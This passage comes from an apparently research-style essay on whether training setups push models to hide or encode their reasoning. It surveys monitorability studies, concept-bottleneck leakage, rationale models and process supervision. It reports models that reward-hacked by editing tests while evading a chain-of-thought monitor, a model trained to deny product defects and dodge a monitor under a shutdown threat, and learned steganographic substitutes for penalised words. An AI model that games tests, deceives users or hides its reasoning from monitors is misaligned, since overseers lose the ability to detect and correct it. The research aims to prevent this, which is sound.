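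An advantage of this kind delays a code more than it prevents one. When both modules can adapt, a small quirk in the formula grows roughly exponentially, because each module's step enlarges the other's next step. Making the initial quirk ten times smaller therefore delays the code by a fixed amount of training, rather than making it take ten times as long. Real models are far more complicated, and a penalty, a limit on length or a better use of English might keep a code from ever becoming advantageous. The published runs can't settle whether a code would eventually develop, as some of them are short. For example, the baseline in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) stops after 500 updates. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have not seen their descriptions turn into a code in any run with a warm start, but they think enough optimization would probably cause this.

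## Judging whether a training setup will push a model to encode its reasoning

Joint training left the autoencoders' descriptions readable, while training on outcome reward led the loan pipeline to pass nationality through its summaries. A developer planning a training run would like to know which result to expect, since a boundary costs money and may reduce performance. The risk of encoded reasoning depends on what the training rewards, whether the model needs written text to earn that reward, and how well the model can use text in ways people can't read.

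Most of the evidence comes from studies of monitorability, which is how well a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning what the model is doing. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, separate two reasons a monitor can fail. The text may lack the information the monitor needs, or it may contain that information in a form the monitor can't read. If a different monitor succeeds on the same text, the information was there, but if every monitor fails, either cause could be responsible. A fall in monitorability therefore doesn't prove that a model is encoding its reasoning, which is the main problem a training boundary can remedy.

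### Where the pressure comes from

Scoring the reasoning text puts the most direct pressure on a model to encode its reasoning, and developers have ordinary commercial reasons to do it. As Baker and colleagues point out, a company that shows users the reasoning has to make it comply with usage policies. The company could instead show users a summary written by a separate model and leave the reasoning unscored. But some pressure would return if users chose between answers partly based on the summaries and the company trained on their choices.

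Reward on the output can also spill over into the reasoning, though Schulz considers it unclear whether this could make a model encode anything. Korbak and colleagues describe a less direct route, in which the people who rate a model's answers also see its reasoning. Their preferences then shape a reward model, which passes them on even if it is never given a chain of thought.

Length limits are harder to assess. Benchmark scores tend to rise as chains of thought get longer, so length becomes a serious expense and developers have good reason to penalize it. Schulz thinks a strong enough penalty could produce a compressed private language. Baker and colleagues worry that models would instead move more of the reasoning into their activations. The difference matters because no boundary around the text can recover reasoning that has moved into the activations.

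Training for performance may be enough to cause language drift. Schulz thinks one limit on this is that the model must still write final answers people understand, which makes it inefficient to maintain a second language for reasoning. He also considers that the best way to reach an answer might involve concepts no human has, but he expects this only at very high levels of capability.

Training documents can also teach a model to conceal its reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reproduced an experiment on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They used synthetic documents first to teach the model to conceal product defects from customers, and then to inform it that a monitor reads its reasoning and that it faces shutdown if the monitor detects concealment. The documents contained no examples of obfuscated reasoning, and they applied no reward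 to the text, so a developer who checked only the reward function would have missed the problem. After training, the model denied the defect in 55.6% of test conversations about a defective product, up from 0.7%, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught only 39.5% of the denials.

### Outcome reward alone

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked monitorability during ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers and proper formatting. They trained two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, for 800 steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction following or mixtures of these. Most of their tests added something to the prompt, such as a hint, that could change the answer. A separate model, the monitor, then read the reasoning and judged whether the addition had changed the answer. The score is the share of influenced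 answers that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears, so a monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25.

In most cases the score rose quickly and then stalled or slipped. Training on mathematics raised it by as much as 0.11 in the first 300 steps, then lowered it by 0.04 in the later steps. Training on the full mixture raised it by 0.15 early and another 0.09 later. These figures somewhat overstate the early gains because they compare the best early checkpoint with the starting model. Science training had the worst results, making the 4-billion-parameter model significantly less monitorable on code questions and on a test for deliberate underperformance.

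The choice of data mattered more than how capable the model became. Monitorability sometimes fell as capability rose. After general training, an extra 600 steps on instruction following raised the larger model's peak score to 0.64, compared with 0.54 for general training alone.

None of this looks like models developing a private code, which is mildly reassuring about outcome reward alone. But the models were small and the runs short. Xiong and colleagues also attribute the gains mainly to more uniform responses and closer attention to the prompt. They did not find that the answers came to depend more on the reasoning, so the early improvement gives little reason to expect the reasoning to stay informative under heavier training.

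### Outcome reward with a length penalty

Anwar and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. For each science question, the model wrote eight responses. If all eight were correct, the training program penalized those longer than the median. The penalty rose from zero at the median length to one at the longest, so the longest response lost its entire reward. If any of the eight was wrong, the program applied no length penalty.

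After 200 steps, the average chain of thought on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, had shrunk from 71 sentences to 24. A judge model rated each chain from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The geometric mean of the two ratings fell, on average, from 3.79 to 3.48 on GPQA-Diamond, from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition mathematics, and from 3.96 to 3.87 on a broader test of knowledge.

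These losses are modest for a text cut by two-thirds. Anwar and colleagues describe the damage as lost coverage, meaning that the shortened text leaves things out. The penalty never pushes the model to trade a correct answer for brevity, so it may be close to the mildest form of this pressure, and 200 steps is short compared with a commercial training run. The experiment doesn't rule out the compressed language that Schulz has in mind, but it suggests that missing steps would appear well before it.

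The researchers also retrained the short-reasoning model to maximize the mutual information between its reasoning and its output, which is how much the reasoning helps predict the output beyond what the prompt alone does. This recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on GPQA-Diamond and kept 80% of the savings in length. A private code would raise mutual information just as well as plain English, so the researchers also penalized changes in how the model responds to a given piece of reasoning. When monitorability falls because a model leaves reasoning out, this kind of retraining may be worth trying before a training boundary.

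### Outcome reward with a monitor's penalty

Training against a monitor of the reasoning has the worst record. Baker and colleagues gave a model coding tasks that it could complete honestly or by tampering with the tests, which the prompt prohibited. When they trained the model only to pass the tests, it learned to cheat and described the cheating in its reasoning. By halfway through training, a monitor given only that reasoning caught almost every case.

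The researchers then changed the reward so that the model had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. The new model produced more honest solutions and cheated less than the original. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now detected almost none of it. In a typical case, the model wrote a sensible plan for fixing the code and then edited a test so that it would pass.

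To find when the penalty stopped helping, the researchers compared the two models while also using the monitor to screen their finished work. They discarded each flagged attempt and drew a new one, up to 32 times. Early in training, the model trained against the monitor produced more honest solutions than the original model and no more cheating ones. About a quarter of the way through, its cheating rose sharply, while the original model's accepted solutions stayed mostly honest. The researchers could detect this change only because they had built tasks where a program can check for cheating. A developer without such a check would see the monitor flag fewer and fewer attempts and might conclude that the training had worked.

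Google DeepMind has reported a similar effect in a small training run not used for any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from the safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by a relative 26%, while hacking-related words in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training signal no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that training pressure on the reasoning made the model mention its hacks less often.

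Neither of these results shows encoded reasoning. Editing a test takes little thought, so the model may simply have stopped writing about it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that hacks this simple succeed only because their monitor couldn't see the model's actions, and that complex hacks might be much harder to carry out without reasoning about them openly. Anwar and colleagues saw much the same in a smaller model they trained to evade a monitor. Its reasoning was readable but often false, describing a general solution when the program contained little besides the expected test answers.

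### When encoding pays

An invented example can show why the same penalty might produce silence in one system and a code in another. Suppose a model can earn its reward by a forbidden method, and a monitor penalizes reasoning that openly describes that method. The model succeeds with probability a if it reasons in writing and a₀ if it doesn't. The permitted method succeeds with probability b. The penalty is λ, and reasoning in code lowers the chance of success by c. The model then has four options:

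- reason openly, for an expected score of a − λ
- use the forbidden method without writing about it, for a₀
- use the permitted method, for b
- encode the reasoning, for a − c

The table starts from a = 0.9, a₀ = 0.3, b = 0.5, λ = 0.5 and c = 0.2, and changes one number at a time.

| Situation | Open | Silent | Permitted | Encoded | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Encode |
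| No penalty (λ = 0) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Reason openly |
| Little need for text (a₀ = 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Stay silent |
| Encoding is hard (c = 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Use the permitted method |

Encoding is the model's best option only when c is smaller than both the penalty and the benefit of writing (a − a₀), and the permitted method does not do better. Removing the penalty removes the reason to encode, even for a model that could do so easily. Where the pressure comes from a score on the text, removing the penalty is the easiest remedy, and a frozen reader would not replace it.

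Real training strengthens whatever the model happens to try, rather than comparing the options and picking the best. A model may therefore never find a code that would earn more reward, or it may settle on the permitted method because it tried that first. The example shows which behavior the incentive favors, but not how long a model would take to learn it.

### Whether the task needs written reasoning

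Korbak and colleagues distinguish between tasks where a model has to write out its reasoning to succeed and tasks where it merely tends to. Monitoring is more reliable when the writing is necessary, because the model can't leave the reasoning out without failing. If training penalizes what the model writes, a model that doesn't need the text can respond by leaving the reasoning out, but one that needs it has to give up the penalized behaviour or find another way to write the reasoning down.

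Developers can estimate how much a model needs written reasoning by measuring how well it performs without a chain of thought. Schulz warns that this measurement can be wrong in either direction. A model barred from reasoning before its answer may reason inside the answer, which makes written reasoning look less necessary than it is. Banning text altogether can make written reasoning look more necessary than it is, because the ban also removes extra computation, which gives models some benefit even when they write only meaningless filler. A model might also underperform on purpose.

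Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability was consistently lower on harder questions. This seems to contradict the argument from necessity, since one would expect a model to need its reasoning most on those questions. They probably got this result because most of their tests concern hints. Following a hint takes little thought however hard the question is, so a model can always leave the hint out of its reasoning.

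Models need written chains of thought less as base models improve. OpenAI measured that improvement by perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a forum post by draganover (2026), collects further evidence that better base models need less written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in the institute's pre-deployment tests. On any given task, a newer model is therefore more likely to be able to respond to training pressure by not writing out its reasoning.

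In the loan pipeline, by contrast, the reader sees only the text. However capable the reader is, the model that writes the text gets less reward if it leaves out nationality than if it encodes it. Closing the bypass therefore increases the pressure to encode information in the text.

### How readily models learn to encode

The evidence on ability is mixed. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, the models that learned substitutes for penalized words kept solving the task in the same way. But *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) found that models have much more trouble learning to reason inside innocent-looking text than learning to hide a given message or to reason in openly unreadable text. They did learn to reason inside innocent-looking text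 in one setting that made hiding information especially convenient.

Hiding a message is easier than reasoning in hidden form, which matters when choosing a training boundary. A single model has to reason in encoded text to conceal its chain of thought, but the writer in a two-module pipeline may only need to pass on a fact for the reader to act on. I therefore expect pipelines to develop codes earlier than single reasoning models under comparable pressure, though no experiment has compared the two directly.

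Control over reasoning text also varies from model to model. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its chain of thought, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist yet. According to Anwar and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon generally writes its reasoning out but can suppress information when a user tells it to. A model may never use these abilities in ordinary work, but they still matter to a developer because training can quickly strengthen an ability the model already has.

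In tests that Schulz summarizes, models evaded monitors more successfully the more help experimenters gave them, and enough reinforcement learning against a monitor let them evade it completely. Schulz calls it an open problem to compare the pressure in a planned training run with the pressure in such a test, so a developer can't yet use a run's length or reward weights to certify that it is safe. The developer can, however, tell in advance whether the run penalizes text that the model needs or withholds from the reader a fact that would raise the reward. If it penalizes needed text, the developer should try to drop the penalty. A boundary is most likely to be worthwhile when the run withholds such a fact.

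## Training the writer first and then freezing it

The strictest training boundary prevents the writer from learning what helps the reader. The developer trains the writer on human labels or examples, freezes it, and only then trains the reader on its output. Developers could use this schedule for a model that splits a question into subquestions, or one that retrieves documents for another model to read.

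The cleanest evidence on this method comes from concept bottleneck models, which are mostly image classifiers whose intermediate output is a list of scores for properties that people have named. For a photograph of a bird, the writer might score "black wings" and "hooked beak", and the reader names the species from the scores alone. People have also labelled the true properties, so researchers can compare the information the reader gets from the scores with the information the scores are supposed to carry, which is much harder to do with a paragraph of text.

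### Three training schemes

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) compares three ways to train such a system. Let x be the image, c its true concept labels and y the correct answer. The writer g turns x into concept scores, and the reader f turns those scores into an answer. L_C is the error on the concepts, and L_Y is the error on the answer.

- In independent training, g minimizes Σ L_C(g(x), c) and f minimizes Σ L_Y(f(c), y). The reader learns from the human labels and receives the writer's scores only at test time.
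- In sequential training, g learns in the same way and is then frozen, while f minimizes Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- In joint training, g and f together minimize Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)], where λ sets the weight on getting the concepts right.

Independent and sequential training produce the same writer, which never receives a signal about the answer. A sequentially trained reader can adapt to the writer's mistakes, but also to habitual patterns in its output. An independently trained reader can't adapt to either. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) lists this as a weakness of independent training, because the reader trains on clean labels and then works from noisy predictions.

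Koh and colleagues tested the schemes on two tasks. The first was grading knee arthritis from 36,369 X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. The second was identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes. The X-ray figures below are root mean square errors, which measure the typical gap between predicted and true grades.

| Training | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species wrong | Bird attributes wrong |
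|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The ordinary network was trained without concept labels, so the researchers measured its concept errors by later fitting simple classifiers to its internal activations.

On X-rays, freezing the writer before training the reader worked as well as joint training and slightly better than the ordinary network. On birds, it did about four percentage points worse than joint training. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) found that a stop-gradient between writer and reader led to about the same reward as joint training in a cooking game for AI agents. The intermediate there consisted of continuous numbers, so the stop-gradient blocked the training signal, which it would not do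 with sampled text.

Joint training also gave the lowest error on the bird attributes, so a developer who checked only average concept accuracy would have picked the jointly trained writer.

### One concept at a time

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested how much of the answer the concepts could account for. They rebuilt the X-ray grader with only one of its ten concepts in the bottleneck, and repeated this for each concept. One clinical sign does not determine the grade, so the error should have risen sharply. For comparison, they gave a reader the true value of the same concept.

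With one concept at a time, the benchmark's error averaged 0.69 across the ten concepts. Independent training averaged 0.68, sequential training 0.64, and joint training 0.47. With all ten concepts, the jointly trained system's error was 0.42, only slightly better than with one. A score that was supposed to describe a single clinical sign must have been carrying much of the information about the grade. It could do so because it was a real number, while the sign takes only a few values.

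The frozen writers stayed close to the benchmark, which is good evidence that the joint writer had adapted its scores to the reader. But freezing does not guarantee that a score depends on the feature it is named after. When Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which parts of a bird photograph affected the "wing pattern" score, the map covered the whole bird for both the independently trained writer and the joint one. They caution that the mapping methods may not suit this use.

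### What a frozen writer gives away

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that a frozen writer can leak a lot of information even if it has never trained on the reader's task. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a writer to give the probability that a digit was a four and the probability that it was a five. The right answer to both was always no. They then froze the writer and trained a reader to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two probabilities. The reader scored 69%, though it should have scored 50% because the right answers were the same for every remaining digit.

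The leak comes from how a classifier produces probabilities. The score for "four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else, so a digit that looks slightly like a four gets a slightly higher score. These small differences preserve some information about where the images lie relative to each other. Odd and even digits lie in different places, so the scores leak parity even when training doesn't reward the writer for encoding it.

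*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the answer that the soft scores ĉ add to the hard, yes-or-no values c:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here H is entropy, or remaining uncertainty. In the digit experiment, c never varies and half the digits are odd, so H(y | c) is 1 bit. A reader that is right 69% of the time leaves at most 0.89 bits of uncertainty. The scores therefore leaked at least 0.11 bits per image.

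In another test, on artificial data, Mahinpei and colleagues compared a reader that received the true concept labels with one that received a frozen writer's scores. Accuracy was 74.5% with the true labels and 95.9% with the scores, close to the 99.3% of a network that received the data directly. When they compressed the same scores into the range from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 89.5%. The size of a leak can thus depend on a technical choice unrelated to what the concepts mean.

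It also depends on the number of concepts. The researchers replaced the named concepts with meaningless ones, each recording which side of a random plane an image fell on. They again had a reader classify each digit as even or odd.

| Random concepts | Yes-or-no labels | Soft scores from a frozen writer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The growth down the columns may explain why the frozen writers in the one-concept X-ray test leaked so little.

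Freezing the writer keeps it from adapting a code to the reader, but a reader trained on the writer's output can still exploit regularities that a person would overlook, like the accidental 60% match in the two-phrasing example. Training the two independently protects better, because a reader trained only on clean labels cannot have learned the writer's regularities.

### What yes-or-no labels change

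A natural remedy is to round the scores. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier whose concepts include "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so these concepts cannot separate them. But a writer can score fur slightly above tail for cats and tail slightly above fur for dogs, and the reader can compare the two scores. If the reader receives only yes or no for each concept, it can't use this difference to tell cats from dogs.

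The researchers compared soft and hard concepts on the bird photographs and on hospital records. The hospital task was to predict a warning score from a patient's vital signs, with 22 concepts such as "severe fever". Their measure of concept accuracy counts a case as correct only if every concept is right.

| Scheme | Hospital: all concepts right | Hospital: answer right | Birds: all concepts right | Birds: answer right |
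|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 1) | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.01) | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

When trained with little weight on the concepts, the joint bird model identified the species correctly in 82.1% of photographs but got the full list of attributes right in almost none. An average error rate can hide this, because the 3.1% per attribute that Koh and colleagues reported for their joint model still means three or four wrong attributes per bird.

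The hospital task gives the cleaner comparison between soft and hard concepts, and hard concepts did one percentage point worse there than soft sequential training. Hard concepts did better on the bird task, but the researchers had given the hard model a larger reader and trained it for 150 passes through the data instead of 60, so the improvement probably didn't come from rounding.

The autoregressive version recovered the lost accuracy. Its writer predicts the concepts one at a time, conditioning each on the earlier ones, so it can learn that fur and scales do not occur together. Soft scores had been leaking some of this information to the reader. Havasi and colleagues improved the answers by making the writer better at predicting concepts, without training it to help the reader.

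They also simulated a supervisor who replaces predicted concepts with true ones. These corrections should improve accuracy, and they did for hard concepts and for soft concepts with independent training. With soft concepts under sequential or joint training, accuracy fell as the supervisor made more corrections, because each one erased information that the reader had been using. If correcting a pipeline's intermediate output makes its results worse, the pipeline is probably leaking information through that output.

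Rounding doesn't always prevent leakage. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), hard labels reduced accuracy to about 50%, as they should, on artificial data where the concepts were useless by design. But Mahinpei and colleagues got 78.3% accuracy on the digits with 100 random yes-or-no concepts, because many answers together can identify an image fairly precisely. A frozen writer's text may leak a lot for the same reason, since each word is a discrete choice rather than a soft score, but a summary contains hundreds of them.

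### Measurements and a defence of leakage

The incentive for leakage is strongest when the concepts leave out something the answer depends on, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as usual in practice. Mahinpei and colleagues had earlier built a small example in which the answer was yes if at least two of three independent signs were positive, but the writer had labels for only two of them. Those two signs determine the answer in half the cases, and in the rest it is equally likely to be yes or no, so a reader that used only them could reach at most 75% accuracy. Joint training reached more than 90%.

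Recent work has made leaks easier to measure. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a shuffling test, which randomly reassigns the concept labels among the images and then retrains the system. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image or the answer, so any accuracy above chance is leakage. Models with hard concepts fell to chance or close to it. A "label-free" model, which gets its concepts from other AI systems instead of human annotators and passes on continuous scores, was almost as accurate as with the true labels.

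*CBM-Bench* (2026) scores each concept separately. For a predicted concept ĉᵢ and its true value cᵢ, the leakage is

max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

which is the extra information about the answer as a share of the total. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of this kind for four designs, each from a single training run. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and two designs with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and largely ignores its concepts. A complete bypass thus gets a nearly perfect leakage score. Scoring concepts one at a time could also miss the cat-and-dog code if the information lay only in the comparison between fur and tail.

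*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that the field has been too strict about leakage, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. With only 22 of the bird attributes, an independently trained model identified 47.6% of species. A model with 500 additional, unlabelled numbers in its bottleneck identified 73.3%, and it still responded properly when someone corrected its concepts. Its training encouraged this behaviour by adding a penalty for wrong answers when the true concepts had replaced the predicted ones, and independent training is the extreme version of that penalty.

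This argument is reasonable for tools that help an expert, who can use a partial explanation and correct it. It is much weaker when the intermediate is meant to show what the system relied on. The extra 26 percentage points came through numbers that no one can read, and in the loan pipeline, information about nationality would pass through those numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concerns about fairness and privacy are legitimate but treats them as general problems of neural networks, outside the scope of the argument.

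### Systems that select words

The same question arises for text in rationale models, where the writer selects a few words from a document and the reader classifies the document from those words alone. The selected words are supposed to be the reason for the answer. The writer can't add words of its own, but it can still use its choice of words as a code.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives a simple example. If the writer selects the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one, the reader can learn to classify every review correctly, even though the selected words explain nothing. The researchers found a milder version in an earlier design that trains both modules together for correct answers. When the task was to judge a beer's appearance from its review, the writer tended to select colour words. Most reviews begin with the colour, so the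 pair could use some colours to mean a good review and others a bad one. The code also generalized poorly, with 76.4% accuracy on new reviews compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the full reviews.

The researchers then made the writer predict the answer before selecting its words, which improved accuracy but also made a code easier to learn. To detect such a code, they trained a separate classifier on the words the writer had left out. If the selected words contain the reasons for the answer, this classifier should do badly. The table gives results on a balanced set of beer reviews, where a classifier with the full text scored 87.1%.

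| How the writer selects | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from the remaining words |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Joint training | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Joint training, writer predicts the answer first | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same, with an opponent | 85.3% | 73.6% |

In the third row, the selected words gave almost perfect agreement with the full-text score, yet removing them did less damage than removing words at random. The writer was evidently using its selection to signal its own prediction. The remedy in the last row adds an opponent that tries to predict the answer from the unselected words during training, and the writer's reward rises when the opponent fails. This forces the writer to select the informative words and lowers accuracy by less than two points.

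### Training the selector and classifier separately

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, removed the joint training. In their method, FRESH, a support model first learns to classify full documents. The researchers use its attention weights or gradients to score how much each word mattered, and a simple rule keeps the highest-scoring words or passage. A new classifier then trains on the kept words alone, and its performance is never used to adjust how words are selected.

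The comparison between FRESH and the earlier joint design covers five tasks, with the length of the selection held fixed. The scores are macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives each class equal weight. Each entry is the score for the best variant of that method.

| Task (share of text selected) | Full text | Joint training | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences (20%) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
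| News topics (20%) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Results of clinical trials (10%) | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews (30%) | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Reading comprehension (20%) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Separate training did better than joint training on four tasks and about equally well on news topics, partly because joint training is hard when the selection is discrete. On sentence sentiment, the joint system's score ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 depending on the random seed, while FRESH stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. Joint training has more freedom in principle, but these systems could not use it reliably. With a much better optimizer, the advantage of separate training might shrink, or the codes might return.

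People could also use the selected passages to judge the sentiment of film reviews. They were right 92% of the time with passages from FRESH and 88% with passages from joint training. But they were right 84% of the time with random passages of the same length, so much of the information was easy to find. On reading comprehension, they scored 69% with FRESH's passages and 65% with random ones.

FRESH guarantees that the classifier used only the selected words from the document, but not that it used them for their ordinary meaning. The support model has trained on the answers and read the full text, so the words it emphasizes may depend on the answer it predicts. Suppose it attends to full stops in positive reviews and commas in negative ones. The new classifier could learn that pattern, even though neither part had adapted to the other. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method does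 not readily show why a passage was selected or how the classifier uses it. They did not train a classifier on the unselected words, a test that would have helped show whether the selections carried this kind of signal.

A concept writer trained on human labels is more plausibly independent of the answer than FRESH's selector is. It therefore matters what a developer trains a writer on before freezing it.

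### When the writer learns again

A deployed writer may not stay frozen for long. The developer will want to improve it, and the pipeline's successful runs are a convenient source of new training examples. But retraining on those runs lets the outcome reward influence the writer again, which freezing had prevented.

The side channel that Havasi and colleagues added to their hard concept models works in the same way. To make up for missing concepts, they let the writer produce extra, unlabelled yes-or-no values, and trained these by policy gradient, with the reader's probability for the correct answer as the reward. They did this deliberately and only for the extra values. The named concepts still train on human labels, and the system can also make predictions without the side channel. But a developer who retrains a whole writer on its successes applies the same pressure to everything it writes,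 including the parts that people rely on.

Checking the retained outputs for accuracy would not fully solve this, because true statements can still carry a private meaning, as in the picture game with human-written captions. A safer way to update the writer is to choose new cases regardless of how the reader did on them and have people give them new labels.

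## Rewarding each step by judgement instead of by outcome

A writer can also keep learning from scores, provided that the judge scores the writer's own text and ignores what the reader later does with it. A person must therefore be able to assess the writer's work before anyone knows the result. The usual way to get such work is factored cognition, which the research organisation Ought describes in its primer *Factored Cognition* as breaking a sophisticated reasoning task into many small, mostly independent ones.

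In 2022, Ought illustrated the idea with a literature review for someone deciding whether to take an iron supplement. The system clarifies the question, including what kind of iron and what benefit the person hopes for, and then searches for studies. For each study, it answers a few narrow questions: whether the participants were similar to this person, whether the trial was randomized, and whether the risk of bias is low enough. It discards any study that fails and summarizes the rest. If no studies are left, it relaxes the question and searches again.

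The final advice is hard to score, because a benefit may take months to appear and one person's experience is weak evidence of what caused it. But anyone with some training can check whether a study's researchers assigned treatments at random. Ought therefore favoured training each module separately, using human demonstrations or feedback for its own small task.

Suppose the developer instead rewards the whole chain for users' ratings of the final advice. The module that checks for bias would then get more reward by rejecting studies whose findings users dislike. It would still answer yes or no, but "biased" would come to mean something closer to "unwelcome". Ought warned more generally that end-to-end training on a global metric changes what the components mean until nobody can interpret them in isolation. It also expected strong pressure to train this way regardless, because doing so can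 almost always improve whatever metric the developer tracks.

### Question decomposition in 2023

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested how small tasks with limited context affect a language model's stated reasoning. The work was done at Anthropic, using a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. In factored decomposition, the model first splits a question into subquestions. For example, to decide whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, it writes a subquestion about when each band formed. It answers each one in a fresh context that contains neither the original question nor the other subquestion, giving 1996 and 2004. It is then given the original question with these answers and chooses "yes". On harder questions, it can insert earlier answers into later subquestions.

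The researchers compared this method with an ordinary chain of thought and with a version that writes the same kind of subquestions and answers in one continuous context. They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four tests.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after someone corrupted the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
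| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

A model that relies on its stated reasoning should change its answer when the reasoning contains a mistake. Most of the improvement on that measure came from the question-and-answer format, since the single-context version showed most of it too. Separate contexts mattered more when the user suggested a wrong answer, because the suggestion wasn't in the context when the model answered the subquestions. The method still lost 9.2 points, presumably because the user's message is in the context when the model chooses the subquestions and when it combines the answers. Isolation also lowered accuracy by about four points, and the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the missing context.

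Radhakrishnan and colleagues changed the prompts without training the model. Their result shows that limited context can partly close a bypass in a fixed model, but not that the subquestions would keep their meaning under training. They hoped that further training would reduce the loss of accuracy. Instead, developers have since mostly used reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought in a single context. Judging individual steps continued as process supervision, which gives a model a separate score for each step of its reasoning.

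### When a step score is not a boundary

Process supervision sounds like a training boundary, but usually it isn't one. Scoring the text adds a term to the writer's gradient but, under ordinary reinforcement learning, leaves the term for the outcome reward in place. Where the judge gives two phrasings the same score, the outcome reward alone decides between them, so the writer in the two-phrasing example would have as much reason to encode as before. A real boundary deletes the outcome term and leaves only the judge's score, m(x,z):

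E[m(x,z) ∇_φ log W_φ(z|x)]

Two phrasings with the same score now put no pressure on the writer, however well the reader has learned to tell them apart.

*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* describes an experiment that kept the outcome reward. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to follow a coin through a series of flips, rewarding correct answers and penalizing strings such as "Heads" and "Tails" in the reasoning. In successful runs, the model wrote letters such as "R" and "L" instead and reached 98% accuracy. When the researchers forced the reasoning to begin with a fixed letter regardless of the flips, accuracy fell to about 55%, so the model was using its letters to keep track of the coin. The researchers would have expected the reasoning to become useless without the outcome reward, because a model can avoid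 such a penalty by writing nothing. A judge who replaces the outcome reward therefore has to reward good work as well as penalize bad work.

Developers often want to reward both the steps and the outcome. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, has a category for methods that combine process and outcome rewards. One of them, for writing database queries, adds a step-scoring model to a yes-or-no reward for the final result. Such combinations may well improve performance, but they still train the writer on the outcome reward. Step scores can also reward the outcome indirectly, if the developer bases them on how often each step led to a correct answer.

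### Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval

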